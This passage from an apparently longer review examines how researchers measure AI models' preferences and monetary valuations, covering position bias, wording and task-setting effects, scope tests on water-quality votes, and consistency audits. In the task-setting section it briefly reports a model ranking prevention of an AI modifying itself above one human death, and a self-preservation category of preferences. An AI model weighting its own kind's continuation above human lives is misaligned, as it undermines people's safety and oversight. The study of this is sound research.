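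The better fit doesn't settle the matter, because averaging removes much of the effect of a position bias whatever caused it. The car example shows that GPT-4o's preference is weaker than its bias at $3,000, but not that it has no preference there. Suppose that the true gap between outcomes $x$ and $y$ is 0.5 standard deviations, which would give $x$ 69% of choices if position had no effect. Now add a bias of 2 towards option A. The model picks $x$ 99% of the time when $x$ is option A, and 7% of the time when it is option B. The average is

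$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi(0.5 + 2) + \Phi(0.5 - 2)\right] \approx 0.53,$$

and a share of 53% corresponds to a gap of only about 0.08. With ten answers in each order, the model would answer A all 20 times in about 47% of such tests, and the researcher would record an exact tie.

Larger gaps shrink less. The table keeps the bias at 2:

| True gap | $x$ chosen as option A | $x$ chosen as option B | Average | Fitted gap |
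|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 7% | 53% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 16% | 58% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 100% | 84% | 92% | 1.41 |

Counterbalancing keeps the outcomes in the right order here, but it distorts the gaps between them. The largest true gap is 6 times the smallest, while the largest fitted gap is about 18 times the smallest. This is a serious problem for an exchange rate, which depends on the size of the gaps, but a minor one for a ranking.

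A researcher can avoid most of the distortion by converting each order's share into a gap before averaging. In the example, the two orders give gaps of 2.5 and −1.5, which average to the true gap of 0.5. This works if the bias shifts both gaps by the same amount and neither share is exactly 0 or 100%. Otherwise, the researcher can add a position term to the fitted model and estimate it from all the pairs together.

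Slightly improving one option would test the indifference explanation more directly. If GPT-4o is exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose $3,100 over the car. If it still answers A in both orders at $3,100 and at $4,000, exact indifference doesn't explain its answers. Either the bias toward A outweighs a real preference, or the model has no settled comparison between cars and sums in that range.

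### Letting the model say "no preference"

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) let GPT-4o decline to choose between lives in the 11 countries for which Mazeika and colleagues had calculated the value of a life. The model rated its preference between each pair of countries on a five-point scale and chose the midpoint, "No preference", every time. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it favoured some countries' lives over others', as in the original study.

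Khan and colleagues averaged ratings for each country, whereas the original exchange rates come from curves fitted to utilities. They did not repeat the exchange-rate calculation with a neutral option, so their result doesn't provide a new figure to replace ten American lives to one Japanese life.

If GPT-4o is indifferent between lives in different countries and expresses indifference by sticking to one letter, its forced choices should have averaged out to an even split. They produced a ranking instead, which casts doubt on the claim that models express indifference this way. GPT-4o may have a slight preference that it doesn't report when it can answer "No preference". This is plausible because most people would approve of the neutral answer and training probably rewards it. Or the forced format may make GPT-4o favor some countries because of an association with their names that has little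 to do with the value of a life.

Khan and colleagues prefer the second explanation and describe such outputs as largely constructed by how the question is asked, but their experiment can't rule out the first. A lean that appears only under pressure could still matter when an assistant has to prioritize one of two aid requests, though neither study tested GPT-4o on such a decision.

They also found large effects from changing only the answer format. They put 180 opinion questions to five models, reversed the order of the answer scale, and had the models reply with either a number or the full text of an answer. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries when people answer the same questions, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

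In another experiment, the models compared pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist versus collectivist. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed their preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions. So did changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach. Khan and colleagues call the change of role trivial, but it is less clearly trivial than reversing a scale, because an applicant and an employer can want different things from a letter.

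### Invisible characters against a $150 price change

A shift in answers is easier to judge when compared with the effect of something that ought to matter. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) makes this comparison for choices between flights, hotels and smartphones. The current version covers four recent models with public weights. In its main example, Flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, while Flight B costs $350 and takes two.

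Mohammadi reads the probability of each answer directly from the model, so none of the variation comes from sampling. Adding four zero-width spaces, which are invisible, raised the probability that Meta's Muse Glimmer picks the cheaper flight from 43.8% to 53.1%. Adding five blank lines lowered the same probability for Google's Gemma 4 12B from 91.5% to 59.3%. Repeating either question unchanged would not have revealed this sensitivity, because the probabilities change only when the text does.

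Mohammadi chose these two cases to show that such shifts can happen, so their sizes are not typical. The first is a small shift in a choice that was already nearly even. To compare shifts fairly, Mohammadi measures them in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. On this scale, the blank lines moved Gemma by 2.0, while a $150 change in the price of Flight A typically moves it by almost five times as much.

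#### Dividing the credit

A broader test uses ten edits to the flight question, such as replacing "costs" with "is priced at", replacing a comma with a semicolon, and putting "A or B" in parentheses. A researcher could reasonably have written any of the resulting questions. The effects of wording and price are not additive. For Muse Glimmer, raising the price of Flight A by $150 lowers the log-odds of A by 3.25 in the original wording, but by 2.50 after all ten edits.

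The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, handles this by averaging over the orders in which one could make the changes. If the ten edits count as a single change, there are only two orders:

| Change | Effect if made first | Effect if made second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of Flight A up by $150 | −3.25 | −2.50 | −2.88 |
| All ten edits | +0.50 | +1.25 | +0.88 |

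The averages add up to −2.00, the combined effect of both changes. The +0.50 is the sum of the values the paper reports for the single edits. Mohammadi treats each edit as a separate contributor, which requires 2,048 versions of each flight question.

For Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 27B, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the 16 flight questions. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more credit on three quarters of them. These totals ignore direction, so edits that push the answer in opposite directions don't cancel out. On the example question, Muse Glimmer's ten edits add up to 1.16 when direction is ignored, but their net effect is 0.50.

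The edits also change the inferred willingness to pay. In the original wording, Muse Glimmer's log-odds of choosing the slower Flight A are −0.25 when it is $150 cheaper and −3.50 when both flights cost $350. If the log-odds change evenly with price, they reach zero when Flight A is about $162 cheaper, so the model would pay about $162 to arrive three hours sooner. After the ten edits, which leave the flights themselves unchanged, the log-odds are +0.25 and −2.25, and the amount falls to $135. This is a rough calculation from a single question, and it counts any preference for the letter A or B as part of the value of time.

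#### Credit for single words

Mohammadi also measures how much each word of the prompt influences an answer, by replacing words with underscores and restoring them in random orders. On the example question, the two prices and two travel times accounted for only 11.2% of the influence on Muse Glimmer's answer. The most influential piece was the letter B in the instruction to answer "A or B".

That figure is less alarming than it looks. The prompt has 49 pieces, and four of them would get 8.2% if all received equal credit. Much of the calculation uses prompts made up largely of underscores, in which a lone "$200" means little. When Mohammadi grouped all the words except the prices and times into one piece for Qwen, their typical share rose from 19% to 65%. Whenever one flight was better on price or time and no worse on the other, all four models gave it a probability above 90%. The effects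 of whole edits are more useful to survey designers, because each edited prompt is a question that somebody might really ask.

A claim that a model has a human-like bias also needs to be tested across different wordings. In one wording, writing "costs only $200" raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight, which is consistent with such a bias. Mohammadi then added "only" to all 1,024 wordings that the ten edits can produce. It raised the probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248. A researcher who tested a single wording could have reported any of these three results as the model's response to framing.

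### Writing for Reddit or for a newspaper

Edits like these don't change the purpose of the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task setting, the job the prompt gives the model while it chooses. In four settings, the model is writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video diary script. In a fifth, neutral setting, it only answers the question. The model reasons briefly in the style of the task before it picks A or B.

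The five models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Trhlik and colleagues used 50 outcomes from six categories, including deaths averted in different regions, animals saved, sums of money, and events such as nuclear war. In each setting, they asked each model to compare every pair ten times in each order, which took 122,500 answers per model across all settings. They then fitted a separate set of utilities for each setting.

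#### A stable outline with moving details

The overall ranking hardly depends on the task. The rank correlation between two settings averages 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. However, a high correlation is easy to get when the list runs from curing Alzheimer's disease to nuclear war. Dividing a ranking of 50 outcomes into five tiers of ten and randomly shuffling the outcomes within each tier would also give an average correlation of 0.96 with the original ranking.

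The models' rankings were more consistent than those in the example, with correlations within single categories averaging between 0.88 and 0.96. But the example shows how Trhlik and colleagues can find both a correlation of 0.96 and that 60.8% of outcomes change rank significantly between at least two settings. Each outcome is compared across ten pairs of settings, and a significant change in any one of them is enough for it to count. Of the individual comparisons, 21.9% were significant, and the average move was 2.5 places out of 50.

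This also helps reconcile the results with the robustness checks that Mazeika and colleagues ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options "Red" and "Blue", and placed the questions after long stretches of software code. The utilities correlated strongly across all these changes. Such correlations are good evidence that the broad order of a varied list is stable, but little evidence that the gap in utility between two similar outcomes, such as a life saved in one country or another, stays the same. The code was also unrelated to the choice, so it didn't give the model a new purpose in choosing.

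The shifts were most common for animals, where 34% of comparisons were significant, and for human lives, at 24%. World events were the most stable, at 7%. Trhlik and colleagues single out self-preservation as another unstable category, but its 22% is barely above the 20% for money. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It didn't do so for any region in the news, Reddit and neutral settings.

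Part of this could be ordinary sensitivity to wording, since a new task also adds new words. Trhlik and colleagues checked this in a companion experiment that asked models to compare countries on qualities such as which has the "better vibes". For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30 and changing the temperature in 8 of 150. All five models also shifted in the same direction, each favouring the Global South more in the video script and the mostly richer Global North more in the neutral setting, relative to its own average.

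Most earlier studies use the neutral setting. In the utility experiment, this setting differed from the others more than any setting except Reddit did, so it isn't a safe substitute for the average of the others.

#### What the 2.47 measures

Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates shift by a factor of 2.47 across five settings for the median pair of outcomes. For each pair, they set the utility of "no change" to zero in every setting, divide one outcome's utility by the other's, and then divide the largest of the five ratios by the smallest. For example, a death averted in one region could be worth 1.2 times a death averted in another when the model writes news, and 3 times as much when it writes for Reddit. If the other three settings fall in between, the factor is 3 / 1.2 = 2.5.

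Fixing the zero makes these ratios meaningful, but they are not exchange rates that give how many lives of one kind equal one of another. A utility ratio of 2 means that one $X$ is worth two $Y$ only if two $Y$ have twice the utility of one, which is generally not true with the logarithmic curves of Mazeika and colleagues. The utility of a life relative to that of $1 million varies by a factor of about 1.9, but for the same reason this doesn't mean that the dollar value of a life nearly doubles.

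The ratio of the largest estimate to the smallest also grows with noise. If the true ratio were the same in all five settings and each estimate had a random error of about 20%, the largest estimate would still typically be about 1.6 times the smallest. With more settings, the gap between them would widen even if the model stayed the same.

Trhlik and colleagues also report the geometric mean of the shifts between two settings, which avoids the dependence on extremes. It is 1.55 for the median pair of outcomes. The two figures describe much the same amount of variation, because if a typical pair among five values differs by a factor of 1.55, the largest and smallest will differ by a factor of about 2.5. The 1.55 better indicates how much a model's answers shift from one task to another, but it also includes noise.

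Utilities near zero cause the largest spreads. If $X$ has a utility of 1 and $Y$ has a utility of 0.1, an error of 0.05 in $Y$ puts the ratio of $X$ to $Y$ anywhere between 6.7 and 20. The same error would barely matter if $Y$ had a utility of 2. Near-zero utilities probably account for much of the upper tail, where one pair in twenty has a spread above 155 for Mistral Small 4. The zero point can also move between settings, which changes the ratios even if the differences between utilities stay the same. The measure also ignores signs, so it can miss cases where the model treats an outcome as good in one setting and bad in another.

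### No values, or values that depend on circumstances?

People's choices also depend on the situation. A film critic may admire a slow three-hour drama but recommend something else for a family evening. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, compared three versions of "Which of these two films do you prefer?" with a request to recommend one to a general audience. As they expected, the preference questions and the recommendation request produced different rankings. This difference doesn't mean that a model has no consistent view of films, because preferring a film and recommending it are different judgments.

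That defence does not work when only invisible characters change. The circumstances are the same, so a shift in the answer is a measurement error, an error by the model, or both. The defence is also hard to apply to changes in word order or punctuation. It partly applies to the first-person version of the waiting question, because that version made the model an adviser as well as changing the wording.

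Differences between task settings are the hardest to interpret. The value of averting a death or saving an animal doesn't depend on who reads about it, although a model could reasonably argue for different things in a Reddit post and a school essay because their readers differ. A person whose ranking of lives changed with the publication would seem to be telling each audience what it wants to hear. A model may be doing something similar by predicting what a typical author of such a text would choose. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a shift in the model's preferences from a shift in its guess about what the user expects.

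Further experiments could help show whether a model has values that depend on the task. If it does, those values should stay the same when a researcher rewords the task, and similar tasks, such as writing a blog post and a video diary, should produce similar values. The country shifts share a common direction, which is some evidence of such consistency. But if rewording the newspaper article task changed the utilities as much as switching to Reddit does, there would be little reason to speak of values at all. Researchers could also ask for the model's own choice after it has written the article. If the model returned to the neutral ranking, that would suggest the article had expressed an author's view rather than the model's own.

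In either case, a statement such as "GPT-4o values one Japanese life at ten American lives" leaves out the conditions under which it held.

### What to vary and what to report

Researchers should check the effect of position first, because it is the easiest to test. They should ask every question in both orders and publish the two sets of results separately, along with the share of pairs in which the model picked the same letter both times. A model that picks the same letter in 5% of pairs may have similar average utilities to one that does so in 60%, but the distances between the second model's utilities deserve much less trust.

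Mohammadi recommends that researchers write down, before they see any answers, which changes to the wording only present the question differently and which should change the answer. Otherwise they can keep the wording that gives the result they hoped for, perhaps without noticing. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the whole design in advance for similar reasons, and having somebody try to overturn the findings. It also helps to include a change that ought to matter, such as a higher price, for comparison. If a semicolon shifts the answer by 0.5 log-odds, that is a minor problem when a $50 difference shifts it by 5, but it ruins the estimate when $50 also shifts it by only 0.5.

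The error margin should cover variation between wordings as well as between repeated answers to the same wording. Suppose five reasonable versions of a question give prices of €3, €4, €5, €7 and €11, each accurate to within €0.30. Reporting "€5, plus or minus €0.30" would describe only one version. "A median of €5, ranging from €3 to €11 with the wording" describes the model better. Collecting more answers to each version would not narrow that range.

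If a forced choice suggests an objectionable ranking, a second run with a neutral option would show whether the ranking persists when the model doesn't have to choose. The report should include both runs.

Researchers should choose task settings that match the intended use. For a newsroom's assistant, utilities from news articles are more informative than utilities from bare questions, and averaging them with results from Reddit posts would make them less informative. Researchers who want to make a claim about the model in general need several settings and should report each one. They also need a baseline for noise. They can estimate it by randomly splitting repeated answers from a single setting into as many groups as there are settings, with the same number of answers in each, and calculating the spread between groups as they did between settings. If groups from one setting differ by a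 factor of 1.4, a factor of 1.55 between settings is mostly noise.

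## How can a valuation be tested when there is no right answer?

Reordering two options or adding a blank line should leave a valuation unchanged. Other changes should raise or lower it, and the direction is often clear even if nobody knows what the good is worth. A household that would pay €300 a year to clean up one river should pay at least €300 to clean up that river and a second one. If a model advises €300 for the one river and €200 for both, at least one of those answers is wrong, but we can't tell which from the answers alone.

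Economists developed checks of this kind for surveys about public goods. Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017) note in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* that surveys are the only known way to value many of these goods, so there is often no market price to compare the answers with. Alexander and Kling argue that the same checks suit language models.

### Content, construct and criterion validity

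Content validity concerns whether the question describes the good, the payment and the decision clearly and believably. The description can affect the result even when the respondents are people. Lupi, Herriges and colleagues (*Getting off the ladder*, 2023) found that combining several measures of water quality into one index can lower the estimated benefit of an improvement. There is also a risk that a model will recognise a published survey and recall its results instead of answering the question.

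Researchers test construct validity by checking whether the answers follow the pattern they should. Theoretical validity means that the answers change as theory predicts, for example that fewer respondents accept a higher tax. Convergent validity means that different ways of measuring the same value, such as a yes-or-no vote and a request to name a sum, give results that agree.

Tests of criterion validity compare stated values with a measure closer to the true value, usually real payments. Alexander and Kling do not assess criterion validity, because a model never pays. They also leave open whether respondents do best by answering truthfully (incentive compatibility) and whether they believe their answers will affect what happens (consequentiality).

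The best-known theoretical check is the scope test, which requires a larger good to be valued more than a smaller one it contains. In *Non-use Economic Values for Little-Known Aquatic Species at Risk*, households would pay $25.11 a year for a large improvement in one fish species, the pugnose shiner. They would pay $80 for five species including the shiner, or $16.00 per species, so the answers pass. A total of $26 would also have passed, even though it implies that the other four species together are worth less than a dollar.

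In 1993, a panel advising the US government after the Exxon Valdez oil spill listed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult" among the faults that make a survey unreliable. Economists still disagree about how much valuations must change with the amount of damage to count as adequately responsive. *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) discusses criteria proposed in 2012. Hardly any earlier survey had reported enough data to apply them.

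The test is also harder when different people are asked to value the small good and the large one, and the same is true for a model that values each good in a separate call.

### Voting on clean water

Alexander and Kling used a survey that Kling had published with Vossler and other colleagues in 2023. It asked households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins to vote on policies to improve water quality, which was rated from Level 1 (natural) to Level 6 (extremely degraded). Each policy would cost the household a fixed annual tax for five years. Alexander and Kling kept the survey's text but withheld the scale's published name, so that models would be less likely to recall the study. They told each model that it was advising a household of four with a stated income. The model could reason freely but had to end with a vote of Yes or No.

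The nine policies combine three improvements with three regions. One improvement raises every area by one level, another brings every area up to at least Level 3, and the third brings every area up to at least Level 2. The region is either the household's own watershed, an equally large watershed elsewhere, or the whole study region, which contains the home and is about 25 times larger. Alexander and Kling asked each model to vote on every policy at ten taxes from $20 to $3,000 and at three incomes, repeating each combination ten times. The six models cast 16,200 votes, all but two of them readable. A model's willingness to pay (WTP) for a policy is the lowest tax at which fewer than half of its votes are yes.

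#### Price

Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the most basic test. The first round covered the two single watersheds at a household income of $75,000, and Haiku voted yes in all 600 of its answers, even when the tax was $3,000 a year, or 4% of income. At that price, GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra voted yes 8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the size of the tax when the watershed was elsewhere, but approved almost any tax for the household's own watershed. The results therefore differ more by model generation and size than by developer.

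#### Scope and income

A policy that brings every area up to Level 2 delivers everything the Level 3 policy does and more, so it should be worth at least as much. Alexander and Kling found only one case where a model valued it less, which was Haiku at the lowest income, and the difference was within the noise. In all 33 comparisons they could score, willingness to pay was also lower for the watershed elsewhere than for the household's own.

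The models did worse when the policy covered a larger region. The whole region includes the household's own watershed, so cleaning it all up should be worth at least as much as cleaning up the watershed alone. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o gave the whole region a lower value in five of eight comparisons. In the clearest case, Sonnet 4.5 valued the Level 3 policy at $919 for the region and $1,620 for the watershed. GPT-4o's violations were within the margin of error. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score. They had recorded their predictions for this test and the income test before the second round, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

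WTP should also rise with income, or at least not fall. It never fell in 69 scored comparisons.

#### How a model can pass by default

These passes are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the highest tax was $3,000. If a model approves a policy at every tax, its WTP is censored, which means the researcher learns only that it is above $3,000. When both policies in a comparison are censored, Alexander and Kling leave the comparison unscored. Haiku approved nearly everything, so it had few chances to fail a scope test. When only the better policy is censored, the model passes, but how much more it would pay is unknown. Much of the data for an income of $200,000 is censored.

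The coarse price scale also hides small reversals. A second estimate, from a logistic curve fitted to all the votes, puts Sonnet 5's WTP for the Level 3 policy at $1,058 for the whole region and $1,220 for the household's own watershed. The difference is within the margin of error, so the result is neither a clear failure nor good evidence of a correct ordering.

Another limit is that the prompt always lists No before Yes, and Alexander and Kling have not yet swapped them. A bias toward Yes, or toward the last option, would raise approval at every tax. For Sonnet 5 and Terra, this would mostly raise the estimated WTP. For Haiku, it could fully explain the flat curve.

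### Do the prices agree with other measures?

The table shows yearly willingness to pay (WTP) in dollars, estimated from the logistic curves at an income of $75,000, roughly the average in the human survey.

| Respondent and policy | Own watershed | Watershed elsewhere | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, at least Level 3 | 1,220 | 485 | 1,058 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, at least Level 2 | 1,808 | 651 | 1,753 |
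| GPT-5.6 Terra, at least Level 3 | 1,184 | 541 | 1,747 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, at least Level 2 | 3,156 | 801 | 3,156 |
| People, at least Level 3 | 217 | 95 | 207 |
| People, at least Level 2 | 492 | 225 | 463 |

(Terra's two values of $3,156 are extrapolations, because they exceed the highest tax.)

The models' prices have a similar pattern to people's but are much higher. Sonnet 5 values a watershed elsewhere at 36 to 40% of the value of the household's own watershed, depending on the improvement, compared with 44 to 52% for people. Over all nine policies, Sonnet 5's prices average about four times the human means and Terra's about six times.

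People's answers are an imperfect standard. For all three improvements, their average for the whole region is slightly below the average for their own watershed. Each difference is within the margin of error, and respondents' own watersheds vary in size, so the comparison is rough. Still, people come no closer to passing this test than Sonnet 5 does. A model could also give sound advice that most people wouldn't follow. But a fourfold or sixfold gap needs an explanation, and the models' coherence on the other tests doesn't explain it.

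The models' WTP also rises faster with income than people's does. Economists measure this with income elasticity, roughly the percentage change in WTP for a 1% change in income. Studies of people usually find elasticities well below 1, while Sonnet 5 and Terra have elasticities between 1.0 and 2.2. When income grows from $35,000 to $75,000, an elasticity of 0.5 raises WTP by a factor of about 1.5, and an elasticity of 2.2 raises it by a factor of more than 5. A model that spent a fixed share of income, without weighing the policy at all, would have an elasticity of exactly 1.

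#### Naming a sum instead of voting

In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked the four older models for the highest tax that a household with an income of $100,000 should accept. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, and GPT-4o mini's from $400 to $1,200. This household was richer than the one in the vote, so its maximum should have been higher. Advising the poorer household to accept a $3,000 tax is inconsistent with setting a maximum of $1,650 for the richer one.

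The contradiction suggests that Haiku's flat curve comes at least partly from the voting format. The named sums may still be wrong, since letting the models reason before naming a sum multiplied Haiku's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3. Economists have another reason to distrust open-ended questions. Johnston and colleagues describe them as known not to reward people for answering truthfully.

### Does a better outcome win more often?

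The water survey covers one type of good. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar apply similar reasoning to the statements that Mazeika and colleagues used. If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 turn statements into seven-step ladders. The original statement is the middle step, with three less desirable versions below it and three more desirable ones above. Each ladder is meant to vary one feature in quality rather than number, for example from a poor generator to an excellent one. GPT-5.5 then checked the order of the steps, after which 100 of the 146 ladders remained.

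Each model then compared every step with the same 30 outside statements, ten times in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with an outside statement gives a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes the strict test if its win rate never falls from one step to the next. The table shows the share of curves that pass, the share with a statistically significant upward trend, and how often the model picks the better of two steps from the same ladder.

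| Model | Reasoning | Never falls | Upward trend | Better step chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | off | 25.3% | 86.1% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | on | 58.2% | 76.8% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | off | 54.1% | 82.3% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | on | 74.3% | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 41.3% | 77.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | on | 58.6% | 66.3% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | off | 76.0% | 63.5% | 98.8% |
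| Claude Opus 4.6 | on | 80.1% | 58.0% | 98.2% |

On average across all 16 combinations of model and reasoning mode, 59.5% of curves never fall. The models can tell which of two steps is better, since they almost always choose it when they see the two side by side. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the models fail to carry this ordering over to other comparisons, and that earlier work overstated their coherence.

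#### When a dip means little

The strict test fails a whole curve if one step wins 10 of its 20 trials and the next wins 9. Even if the true win rate rose from 50% to 55% and all the trials were independent, the observed rate would fall about 32% of the time, and each curve has six such steps.

However, sampling noise should matter less here than in this example. The researchers ran the models at temperature zero, where a model tends to repeat its answer, so the 20 trials are closer to two questions, one in each order. Sensitivity to wording remains a problem, because every step is a different sentence, and Mohammadi's experiments show that changes which don't affect the options can still shift a choice.

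Some steps may also change more than the intended feature. When GPT-5.5 checked the 146 ladders for this, 9 clearly passed, 22 clearly failed and the rest were inconclusive. The researchers kept inconclusive ladders that passed the other checks, so at least 91 of the final 100 are inconclusive on this point.

The results look much better on less strict measures. On average, the best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls accounts for 93% of the variation in win rates. An average of 77.2% of curves have a significant upward trend, though this figure may be too high because the test treats 20 nearly identical answers as 20 separate pieces of evidence. Ajayi and colleagues also found that the step number helped predict choices left out of a fit for 1,434 of 1,497 combinations of model and ladder.

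The measures diverge widely for GLM-4.5 Base, a model without post-training. Only 10.1% of its curves never fall, but 87.4% have an upward trend. The paper's supplement suggests that the model has a strong trend in the wrong direction, but the 87.4% figure contradicts this. Small dips in otherwise rising curves more likely explain the 10.1% figure.

The supplement also describes a test that resamples the answers to see whether a dip could be noise. The paper's tables don't include the test's results, so it is unclear what share of the failures are real reversals.

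#### Curves stuck at 0% or 100%

The strict test can also be too lenient. If a model chooses every version of a good outcome over nuclear war, the win rate is 100% at all seven steps and the curve passes. These choices are coherent, but they don't show that the model responds to the improvements. They resemble the censored comparisons in the water study.

Opus 4.6 seems to have many such curves. With reasoning on, 80.1% of its curves never fall but only 58.0% have a significant upward trend, so at least 22% pass the strict test without a clear rise. Across the 16 combinations, the two measures correlate at about −0.5, so the models that do best on the strict test tend to show a clear trend less often.

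This complicates the finding that reasoning makes models more coherent. In all three sizes of GPT-5.4, reasoning raised the share of curves that never fall but lowered the share with an upward trend. It may have removed real reversals, flattened more curves at 0% or 100%, or both. A more informative score would leave out the flat curves and report their number separately.

#### Does coherence grow with scale?

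Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had fewer preference cycles and followed the rule for lotteries more closely. Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern in their strict test. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 in both modes, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

But the last column of the table rises with size within the GPT-5.4 family, from 95.8% to 98.4% to 99.0% without reasoning, and from 98.5% to 99.2% to 99.4% with reasoning. Whether coherence grows with scale therefore depends on which kind of coherence one measures. Larger models can be better at ordering similar outcomes and at avoiding cycles among very different ones, yet still give uneven answers when comparing a slightly improved outcome with something unrelated. The ladder study is good evidence against a general claim that coherence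 grows with scale, but it doesn't overturn the specific trends Mazeika and colleagues reported.

With reasoning on, 89% of curves about life and species never fall, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training data. That may be right, but the results by topic need similar care because the religion category contains only one ladder and the personal freedom category only three.

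### Do all the answers fit one dollar scale?

A ladder tests only the order of the outcomes. Prices allow a stricter check, because the differences between them should add up. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model's statements about what a user would pay can all come from one utility function measured in dollars. This consistency matters for assistants that convert a user's description of what they want into numbers and then search for the best offer.

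Suppose that the user would pay at most $400 for flight $x$ and $550 for flight $y$. Offer A sells $x$ for $300, which leaves the user $100 better off. Offer B sells $y$ for $380, which leaves them $170 better off. B could therefore become $70 more expensive before the user would be indifferent. In general, if $U$ is the most the user would pay for an item, $p$ the price of $x$ and $q$ the price of $y$, the change in B's price should be

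$$[U(y) - q] - [U(x) - p].$$

If a model names $400 and $550 when asked about each flight separately, but says B's price could rise by only $20, no single dollar utility fits its answers. Ford and colleagues call the comparison between these two types of question P2. Their other check, P1, uses only questions about pairs of offers. If moving from A to a third offer is worth $30 and moving from there to B is worth $40, moving directly from A to B should be worth $70.

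#### How the audit works

The researchers wrote questions about flights, apartments and hotel rooms, with three descriptions of a user's wishes for each. For example, one flight customer mainly wants a low fare, and another mainly wants a short trip. Six models each answered 300 questions 15 times.

For each model and user description, a program searches for the dollar values that best fit all the average answers. It can give every flight, apartment or room any value, with no assumption about how much an hour or a bedroom is worth. The remaining error is the part of the answers that no set of values can explain.

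Even a perfectly consistent model would show some error, because its answers vary. The researchers estimate this error by simulating answers that follow the best-fitting utility but vary as much as the model's real ones. If the real error is larger than nearly all the simulated errors, they reject the hypothesis that the model is self-consistent.

#### What it found

Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B failed for all nine user descriptions. Qwen 3.6 27B failed for four. The local checks show where the answers disagree most:

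| Model | P1: direct answer differs from the sum | P2: pair answer differs from item answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 41.7% |

Rejection rates should be read together with the size of the errors, because contradictions are harder to detect when a model's answers vary more. For apartments, the audit rejects none of the three descriptions for Qwen and all three for Opus 4.8, but Qwen's answers vary more and its remaining error is larger, averaging $65 against $38 for Opus 4.8. Qwen's low rejection rates therefore don't make it the most consistent model.

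The average error is 1.6 to 6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, but 19 to 45% for hotels. The hotel questions are unusual because they combine ratings of 0.5, 2.8 and 5 stars with prices of $100, $550 and $1,000, so one offer is a half-star room for $1,000 a night. Ford and colleagues caution that the sets of questions differ too much to compare the three domains fairly.

Some of the contradictions would change a decision. In 2 to 12.5% of the P2 comparisons, depending on the model, the item prices clearly favour one offer and the direct comparison clearly favours the other. An assistant could then recommend either flight to the same user, depending on whether its designer had it price the items or compare the offers directly.

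Errors can also build up when a designer breaks a comparison into small steps. In a separate test on four flight and apartment comparisons, the gap between GPT-OSS 120B's stepwise and direct answers grew from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen. For GPT-5.5, the gap grew from 6% to 12%.

A rejection doesn't show which of the conflicting answers is closer to the user's wishes. It also depends on a dollar being worth the same to the user whatever they have already spent, which may not be true for someone on a tight budget. People contradict themselves about prices too, and Ford and colleagues did not ask them the same questions, so the audit can't show that models are less consistent than the users they would act for.

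### Why a pass cannot certify a price

A failed test can be informative even when the true value is unknown. Haiku's 600 yes votes, for example, do not measure what clean water is worth to a household. Passing is much less conclusive. An assistant could pass because its prices rise with income and with the size of the good, and its answers all fit one dollar utility. A second assistant that multiplied the same utility by six would pass the same consistency tests, yet it would advise a household to pay up to $1,800 for a policy that the first values at $300. A comparison with people's answers would separate the two assistants, but only by treating those answers as the standard.

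## How does this compare with revealed preference in economics?

Ford and colleagues checked whether a model's stated prices can all come from one utility function. Economists have an older test that needs only a record of what someone bought and what everything cost, not stated prices. It builds on Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal that buying something reveals a preference for it over anything else the buyer could have afforded.

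### A contradiction in two purchases

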